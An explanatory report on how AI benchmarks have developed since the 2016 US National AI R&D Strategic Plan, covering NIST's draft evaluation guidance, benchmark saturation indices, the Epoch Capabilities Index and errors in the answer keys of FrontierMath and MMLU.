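# The 2016 US call for AI benchmarks and the measurement of AI progress since

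## What the 2016 plan asked for and what a benchmark is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a procedure and a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers run benchmarks to learn whether a new method beats an old one, developers publish scores when they release a model, and buyers look at those scores when choosing between products. In October 2016, the US government made better benchmarks one of its aims for AI research in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Ten years later, the value of benchmark scores depends on whether a test can still distinguish between the best systems, whether its scores are correct, and what a correct score is evidence for.

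Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research funding arm, chaired the interagency task force that wrote the plan. Its members came from agencies including NASA, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which has done most of the follow-up work on benchmarks. The task force set out seven "strategies" for federally funded research and wanted the money to go where industry was unlikely to invest. It did not tell any agency what to do, and according to the cover letter, agencies would keep to their own priorities and budgets. Strategy 6, on measurement, therefore describes a need without specifying who should meet it.

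### The four parts of Strategy 6

Strategy 6 takes up less than four pages and covers standards, benchmarks, testbeds and community engagement. A standard is a document of requirements or guidelines that many parties agree to follow. The National Science and Technology Council wanted standards in ten areas, including software engineering, safety, privacy and traceability, and cited as an existing example a 2015 engineering standard that sets a common vocabulary for robots. A testbed is a physical or virtual environment in which researchers can run experiments under realistic conditions. The government holds much sensitive data that it cannot release, so the task force proposed letting outside researchers work with it in secured environments. Community engagement meant getting companies, academics, users and agencies to take part. Because taking part costs money, the task force suggested that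 agencies write AI standards into their requests for proposals to give companies a reason to pay.

A benchmark is different from a standard or a testbed. Suppose a highway department wants software that finds cracks in photographs of bridges. It collects 1,000 photographs, which are the test items. Engineers inspect the bridges and record which photographs show a crack. Their verdicts are the ground truth, the answers that the department will treat as correct. The metric is the share of photographs that a program classifies correctly. The procedure is to show each program each photograph once, at full resolution, and require it to answer "crack" or "no crack". The test items, ground truth, metric and procedure together make up the benchmark. If the department then decides to buy only software that finds 99% of the cracks, that rule is a standard, and the department can use the benchmark to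 check whether a program meets it. A disused bridge with cameras on it, where developers can try out their programs, is a testbed.

The example also shows that a score depends on how each part of the benchmark is chosen. If only 50 of the 1,000 photographs show a crack, a program that always answers "no crack" scores 95% on accuracy but zero on the share of cracks found. And if two engineers disagree about a hairline mark, somebody has to decide the correct answer before scoring can begin.

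### What the benchmark passage demands

The task force wanted benchmarks to provide measurements for developing standards and checking compliance with them. It also wanted benchmarks to drive innovation by directing researchers toward "strategically selected scenarios", and to provide "objective data to track the evolution of AI science and technologies".

One test cannot easily serve all these purposes, a problem the task force did not discuss. A compliance test has succeeded when every product passes it, but a test meant to track progress is useless at that point because it can no longer measure improvement. A test meant to drive innovation has to be hard enough to be worth working on, and once people work on it, they start to tailor their systems to the test.

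The National Science and Technology Council listed accuracy, complexity, trust, competency, risk, uncertainty, explainability (how far people can follow a system's reasons), unintended bias, comparison with people, and economic impact as things to measure, and said the list was not complete. Accuracy can be measured by counting correct answers once the ground truth exists. Comparing a system with people requires a second experiment, in which people do the same items under similar conditions. Trust and explainability had no agreed unit in 2016. Economic impact depends on who uses the system and for what, so a set of questions with an answer key cannot measure it.

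Two further demands concern how to run a test. The first is for standard testing methods that prescribe "protocols and procedures for assessing, comparing, and managing the performance of AI technologies". Without them, two laboratories can run the same items and get different scores because one allowed three attempts and the other allowed one. The second demand, a page later in the part on community engagement, is that benchmarks must include methods for defining and assigning ground truth. The task force gave this a single sentence and described no such method.

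The 2016 plan took its examples of good benchmarking from robotics, but described them as "limited by being domain-specific". It called for more standards, testbeds and benchmarks across a broader range of domains, which in 2016 most naturally meant more programmes of the same type, one for each field.

### The programmes it held up as models

NIST had long experience with such work. It dates its first evaluations, which were of automated fingerprint identification, to the late 1960s. The council's plan singled out three later efforts.

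The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, which NIST started in 1992, tests methods for searching text. NIST gives every participating group the same large collection of documents and the same queries. Each group runs its own search system and returns a ranked list of documents for every query. The collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so NIST pools the documents near the top of the groups' lists, has human assessors judge the pool, and counts everything outside it as irrelevant. Pooling is one answer to the demand for a way of assigning ground truth, but a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document outside the pool. By 2016 more than 250 groups had taken part, and the National Science and Technology Council repeated the view that TREC's shared data had revitalised research on search.

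The Face Recognition Technology evaluation of 1993 gave developers a standard set of face photographs and a protocol for scoring their algorithms. It grew into the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST continued to distribute data and set challenge problems, but it also ran sequestered tests, in which the evaluator withholds the test items and runs the developers' systems itself, so that developers cannot tune their algorithms to the test photographs. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST now uses the same arrangement to test models that interpret images.

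The third model was a set of tests for emergency response robots. The test items are physical tasks, such as climbing a staircase of fixed dimensions, and a robot repeats each task often enough to give statistically significant data. Fire departments and other buyers can then compare robots numerically. The test methods were becoming formal standards through ASTM International, a standards body, and a robot rescue competition used versions of them to challenge researchers. The plan also mentioned a newer contest, which NIST ran with the engineers' association IEEE, on how well industrial robots adapt to changes in their work.

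Each of these programmes set a task that a buyer could name, such as finding documents or matching a face, and gave every entrant the same data or apparatus. NIST had no stake in who won because it sells no search engines or robots.

General-purpose models, which the same company may sell for writing code, answering medical questions and summarising contracts, fit this pattern poorly at each point. They have no single task, so any set of test items is a small sample of their possible uses, and somebody has to argue that the sample is fair. Common data is harder to keep clean, because developers train these models on much of the public internet, where published test items also end up. Developers run many of the tests themselves and announce the results. Even equal treatment becomes ambiguous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments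 and government bodies, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), separates the scoring of answers, which should always be the same for every model, from the way an evaluator obtains them. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a low score is then weak evidence of what the second model can do.

### What the task force did not foresee

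Strategy 6 does not mention saturation, which occurs when a benchmark's top systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. The closest remark, that standards must keep pace with "rapidly evolving capabilities", is about the risk that standards will arrive late. The omission is a little surprising, since the plan describes NIST's face recognition work as a periodic programme that evolved over the years. New rounds with new photographs remedy saturation, but they also make it harder to compare this year's score with one from ten years ago, and a government needs that comparison to track how a technology evolves.

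The plan also doesn't address construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The task force asked for "relevant and effective" testing methods but didn't explain how to establish relevance. The National Science and Technology Council came closer in Strategy 5, on shared datasets, which required datasets to be representative of challenging real-world applications "and not just simplified versions". This is effectively a validity requirement, but it covers only the choice of data, not the inference from a score to an ability. The omission did little harm for the programmes the task force had in mind. If a police force wants to match faces and the test consists of matching faces, the score is a fairly direct measure of the ability it needs.

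### Later federal plans

The council updated the plan in 2019 and again in 2023. Both versions kept the strategy on standards and benchmarks. The 2019 version added a strategy on partnerships with industry, and the 2023 version added one on international collaboration. In April 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited public comment on a further edition, which does not seem to have appeared. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported in August 2026 that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may refer to this edition.

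The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It recommends more than 90 policy actions, over 25 of which name NIST. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee quote the actions on evaluation. NIST is to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to run their own evaluations, maintain evaluations related to national security, and convene meetings on evaluation practice at least twice a year. It is also to lead efforts in particular fields to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". Economic impact was also on the 2016 list of metrics. The plan covers a narrower range of measurements than Strategy 6 but makes it much clearer who is responsible for them.

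### NIST's draft protocols

On January 30, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, released draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). It is the most direct response so far to the 2016 demand for protocols. In the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI conceded that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

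The draft contains nine practices in three groups, the first of which deals with purpose. An evaluator should write down what ability it wants to measure and how it will use the result, then record whether each benchmark it considers measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI believes automated benchmarks work well on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well on tasks that involve subjective judgement or human participation.

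The second group covers running the test. CAISI's proposed principles are that results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and evaluators should decide how hard to work at getting the best performance out of a model. It highlights internet access as an important setting because a model with a search engine may look up the answers. Evaluators should also track their results and look for bugs in the evaluation.

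The last group is about reporting. CAISI wants evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, share details and data, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covered. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for that uncertainty in more mathematical detail.

AI 800-2 tells evaluators how to design their own procedures and asks them to disclose what they did, whereas TREC gave every group the same procedure. It is therefore not a standard protocol in the 2016 sense, and two careful evaluators who follow every practice can still produce scores that shouldn't be compared directly. A single fixed procedure might well be worse, given how differently models respond to prompts and tools. But without one, readers have to use the disclosures to reconstruct the comparison over time that the task force wanted.

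Commenters mostly praised the draft and asked for more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objected that it concentrates on accuracy and treats reliability as an extra. If two AI agents each complete 70% of their tasks, an owner can plan around the one that always fails the same tasks, but not the one that fails different tasks in every run. The Princeton group ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and varying the conditions and the wording of instructions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. Those models are now old, and the group called its findings preliminary, but the argument for repeated runs does not depend on how far reliability lagged.

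*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations, criticises what evaluators choose to measure. It draws on a trial in which NFHA followed the draft to test whether language models steer home buyers by race. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators set the objective, and that the draft gives no guidance on discrimination at that stage. In its experience, existing benchmarks were not built to detect steering. The signatories asked NIST to require discrimination tests in high-stakes fields and to fund new benchmarks in housing, lending, employment and similar areas. The 2016 task force had listed unintended bias among its metrics, and its main request was for benchmarks in more domains, so the letter largely repeats the 2016 call from outside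 the government.

The Box Commons, a smaller group that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event, with no advice on when to repeat it, although developers keep changing their models after release.

The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and CAISI does not plan to publish the comments. No final version appears to have been released. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guidance on AI 800-2 in July 2026, it still linked to the January draft. That guidance includes the two ideas missing from Strategy 6: evaluators should check whether a benchmark is saturated, and they should justify the claim that it measures the intended ability.

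A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to build an assessment around its own goals. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "Athlon" suggests a contest with many events. The organisation puts a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could therefore build different assessments of the same model. The method suits a buyer who needs to know whether a system will work in one place, and it allows for real-world effects that an answer key leaves out. It is poorly suited to tracking AI as a whole, because assessments designed for different organisations have no common scale. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

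NIST has since turned to a third kind of evaluation, which measures uplift, the difference that access to an AI system makes to what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on the subject on November 24, 2026, and comments are open until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI since an executive order announced in September in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

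## Saturation: when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems

A single benchmark can rarely supply the long record of progress that the National Science and Technology Council wanted. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects benchmark results.)

If the top systems can't be told apart but score well below the ceiling, the highest score any system could reach, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated. In the bridge photograph example, the benchmark is saturated if the five best programs all classify between 98% and 99% of the photographs correctly. If they all get between 60% and 61%, it has stagnated, perhaps because the photographs are blurred or because every developer relies on the same inadequate method. A stagnated benchmark can recover, whereas a saturated one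 has no room for the scores to spread out again. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new type of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may separate the systems on a stagnated benchmark.

Saturation is different from reaching human level. Chess programs are far better than any human player, yet tournaments still rank them against each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains that organisers start games from lopsided positions because the programs would draw endlessly from the normal one. A benchmark can also saturate while people are still ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models win over 90% of runs on the basic setting of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. On the hardest setting, the best model wins 20%, and top human players win an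 estimated 85%.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned the definition into a number calculated from the scores of a benchmark's five best models. Let n be the number of items in the test, and let s₁ and s₅ be the first- and fifth-ranked scores, written as fractions. A different set of items would have produced slightly different scores, and the standard error measures the size of this variation. For a score s, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with √n in this formula, which makes the error larger. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

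The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is then

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 "very low", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and above 0.9 "very high".

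Suppose there are 400 bridge photographs, and the first and fifth programs score 92% and 88%. Using 20, the square root of 400, as the sample size gives a standard error of √(0.0736/20 + 0.1056/20), or about 0.095. The gap of 0.04 is 0.42 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.42²), or about 0.84, which counts as high saturation.

Using the full 400 in the formula instead of 20 lowers the standard error to 0.021, raises R to 1.89 and reduces the index to about 0.03, which is "low". But a difference normally has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level, and an R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02. The usual test therefore still fails to separate the two programs, so a benchmark can have a "low" index without reliably distinguishing its first model from its fifth.

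The formula also has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. A stagnated benchmark can therefore get as high an index as a saturated one, and will often get a higher one, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. If the two programs had scored 52% and 48%, the same four-point gap would have given an index of 0.94. In the real data, LiveBench, a regularly updated test on which the top models score about 79%, has an index of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, where the top five score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench looks more like stagnation, though this can't be determined from the index alone.

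### The study of 60 benchmarks

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. Of these, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

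The group tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | What the group found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public tests, compared with private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
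| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests, compared with human-written ones | All 60, by method | Expert-written tests were less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were new |
| Tests with closed answers, such as multiple choice, compared with open ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | A modest trend with age; no significant link with popularity after allowing for age |
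| Tests built from templates, compared with varied ones | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and test size matter most for saturation, that having experts write the benchmark probably helps it resist saturation, and that keeping the test secret does not protect it. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven.

The headline count depends heavily on the choice of √n. When the group recalculated the index with the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Recalculating the index for the five benchmarks whose figures the group prints in full shows how much the values can change.

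| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

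LiveCodeBench is one of the 29 saturated benchmarks, yet by the ordinary formula its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart, a clearly significant difference. Even that formula probably overstates the noise, because it treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. Models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the gap between their scores more certain. However, leaderboard scores also contain noise unrelated to the number of items, such as differences in prompts, and a larger standard error allows for some of this noise. But the group chose the square root as a compromise, without deriving it from measurements of that noise. "Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is therefore best read as a rough figure that a different reasonable formula would change.

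The finding on test size follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items, so a bigger test gets a lower index even if the models' scores stay the same. With 10,000 photographs instead of 400, scores of 92% and 88% would give an index of 0.41 rather than 0.84. More items do allow a test to detect smaller differences, which is a good reason to add them, but this could be known without collecting 60 benchmarks.

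Age had an even weaker association with saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. But in a regression with all the properties, age and test size were the two most consistent predictors. The study looked at benchmarks at a single point in time, so it can't show how fast any one of them saturated. It also left out benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards. Developers tend to drop a test once it stops being useful, so this exclusion may have hidden some of the effect of age.

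Four private benchmarks are far too few to reject the idea that secrecy helps. Even if private benchmarks had only a 25% chance of being saturated, about half the rate in the whole sample, a group of four would contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time. Private tests plausibly saturate eventually, because models can become good at a task without seeing the test items, but whether secrecy delays this is an open question. The result on expert-written tests is more encouraging, and the research group named BIG-Bench Hard and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as old tests that had resisted saturation. However, the group's data come from models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are now more than a year old.

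### When "saturated" means "solved"

In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for that model, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks: FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 98%; ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle benchmark, with 99.9%; and ExploitBench, a security test, with 100%. The word here means that one model is close to the ceiling. If its rivals are well behind, the benchmark still separates the top systems and isn't saturated in the sense used by Akhtar and colleagues. In either sense, a reader is likely to conclude that AI has now mastered the ability in question. That conclusion needs several premises:

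1. The top models are near the ceiling, and not just near each other.
2. Their scores are correct.
3. The models would do as well under the conditions in which people will use them.
4. The items cover the whole of the ability.
5. The remaining errors are rare enough not to matter.

LiveBench scores have stalled at 79%, and the benchmark no longer separates the best systems. The accuracy of a benchmark's scores depends on whether its answer key is correct and whether the models had already seen the answers. An audit of FrontierMath set out to check the answer key.

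The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can make a large difference to the model's score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results from the foundation that runs the benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, a "Provider Adapter". If ARC-AGI-3 is solved, it is solved by Astra together with particular software, and a user with a different set-up cannot count on the same score.

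The hardest premise to defend is usually that a benchmark covers the full range of a task. According to Mantell and Stewart, Astra wins 98% of its Slay the Spire runs on the basic setting and 17% on the hardest. If a benchmark had included only basic runs, Astra would have appeared to have mastered the game.

How many errors are acceptable depends on the use. A program that misses one in 50 cracked bridges scores 98% for detection, but a highway department may reasonably refuse to buy it. Small tests can't measure rare errors reliably. A program that goes wrong on one photograph in 1,000 has a 67% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 400.

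For some benchmarks, saturation does mean that the task is solved. The department can conclude this for its own purposes if it draws its photographs at random from its own inspections, has engineers check every bridge, runs the programs as it will in service, and knows what error rate it can accept. The same reasoning rarely works for "mathematics" or "programming", because no list of items comes close to covering the ability.

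### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one breaks the record, because 40% on the new test may represent more ability than 95% on the old one. Schools face the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and the standard solution there is item response theory. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that relate a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to responses that people can observe. A common version uses the logistic formula

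expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the test taker, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the score rises as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

The formula shows why differences between models are hard to detect on a saturated test. If two models are one unit of ability apart and α is 1, they should score 98.2% and 99.3% on an easy test, with a difficulty four units below the weaker model's ability. On a hard test, with a difficulty equal to the weaker model's ability, they should score 50% and 73%. With 400 items, the gap is about 1.4 ordinary standard errors on the easy test, which is too small to be significant, and almost 7 on the hard test.

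An evaluator can also use the formula to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test A and 12% on test B, again with slopes of 1. Test B must then be about two units harder than test A. If a newer model scores 50% on B, it is about two units more able than the old one. It would score about 88% on A, so there is no need to run it on that test. If enough models have taken more than one test, the evaluator can link the earliest benchmarks to the latest in a chain.

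### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most models had scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Item response theory normally uses the answer to each question, but few evaluators publish those, so the group treated each benchmark as one large question and used the average score on it. They then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

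Many different sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling all of them has no effect if every slope is halved. The group therefore fixed the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's regularly updated version. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks, and the index keeps old saturated ones because they extend the scale back to weaker models. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI published a new method for fitting the index, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. It produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The published score is the average of those values, and comes with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.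 The scale is now set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. With a fixed number of questions, benchmark designers have to trade precision against range. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty give precise results over a narrow range of ability, while questions that vary widely in difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

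Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record score of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The new method also lets Epoch AI state how confident it is in a ranking. It gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 169 in October, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166.

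The index can also show changes in the speed of progress, which no single benchmark could do for long. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year on their original scale until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. They were cautious about such findings. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

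### Limits of the index

The unit is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one, so a score of 174 doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. But Epoch AI claims that equal distances are comparable, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this. The distances depend on Epoch AI's assumption of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, but mostly keep the models in the same order.

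The same essay offers another explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are best at. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The fitting procedure is meant to correct for slope, but it can do so only if every benchmark follows the same curve. WeirdML, taken alone, shows no acceleration. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive. Models did keep improving, but it is less certain that they improved twice as fast. Similarly, rankings may carry over to new tasks more reliably than scores do.

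A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 170 on mathematics, 164 on software and 166 overall. (The overall figure had risen to 169 by October. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so they can shift as new results come in.) In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, replaced the single number with four abilities, which it labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering. This model was much better at predicting scores that had been left out of the fit. The problem with one number is obvious when human test takers are included, as they were here, because most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while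 many AI models show the opposite pattern. But the data were barely sufficient for four abilities, since the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark. It had to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, before its repeated runs agreed on what the four abilities were.

The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, including wrong answers and developers tuning their models to the tests. A high value does not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the index's top two models real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the organisation's standard for its employees.

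A common scale does not remove the need for harder tests either. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the formula predicts 99.3% for a model at 169 and 99.8% for one at 174. Separating them clearly takes a benchmark with a difficulty of around 170, where the same two models would score about 45% and 70%. Epoch AI only rates a model that has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a future model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no rating. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new tests, because few models do well on them at first.

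*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows another evaluator dealing with saturation. Artificial Analysis already uses a "hard subset" of one physics benchmark. The leading models scored 79, 78 and 75 on a preview of its new robotics test, and its staff are already adding harder tasks.

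## Whether the scores are correct: wrong answers, leaked items and cheating

A score of 80% means that a system can do 80% of the tasks only if the answer key is right, the items were new to the system, and the system did the tasks as the test's designers intended. Wrong answers in the key usually lower scores, while leaked items and cheating raise them. These errors can partly cancel out, so a score that is wrong for several reasons may still look plausible.

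### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath's answer key should have been one of the most reliable in AI testing. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. A model submits each answer as a short piece of Python code, so marking requires no judgement. The original version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4.

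The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two errors from January 2026, one in the grading program for a Tier 4 problem and one in the statement of another. Epoch AI regraded old answers to the first problem and tested every model that had scored over 10% on a corrected version of the second. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, which raised its score by about four percentage points, since Epoch AI tests models on 48 of the Tier 4 problems (the other two are public). GPT-5.2 on its "xhigh" setting gained only one problem.

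On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. It released version 2 of the benchmark on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. That leaves 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

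The corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share e of the problems has a wrong key. If a model solves those problems as often as the others but never gets the point, then

measured score = true score × (1 − e)

With e at 42%, two models that can solve 80% and 60% of the problems would score 46% and 35%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12, and a perfect model would get only 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some faulty items may still have given credit for correct answers. But scores on a benchmark with many wrong answer keys can easily appear to stagnate, and people may blame the models.

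OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, or about one mistake in 43 problems. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier record holder, had scored 13% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The corrections explain little of this rise. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems, so about 30 of the 48 it used for testing were sound. Even if all six problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were sound, it solved only about 20% of the sound problems.

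Older tests also contain errors, which researchers can find more easily when the questions are public. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their results. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

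Those 61 questions lower every model's score by 1.1 points, so the ranking doesn't change. But they matter more as scores approach 100%. A model that scores 95% has about 270 recorded mistakes, and more than a fifth of them would be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

Unanimous disagreement also misses many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those. Adding the other 51 brings the known errors to 114, or 2.1% of the questions. On a test like MATH-500, where one point separates the first and fifth models, a 2% error rate could hide or reverse the difference if the models answer the faulty questions differently.

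Using models to correct a test for models risks circularity, because the models may share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of that agreement will be due to wrong keys, but it means that a unanimous vote by models can't settle a dispute over the key.

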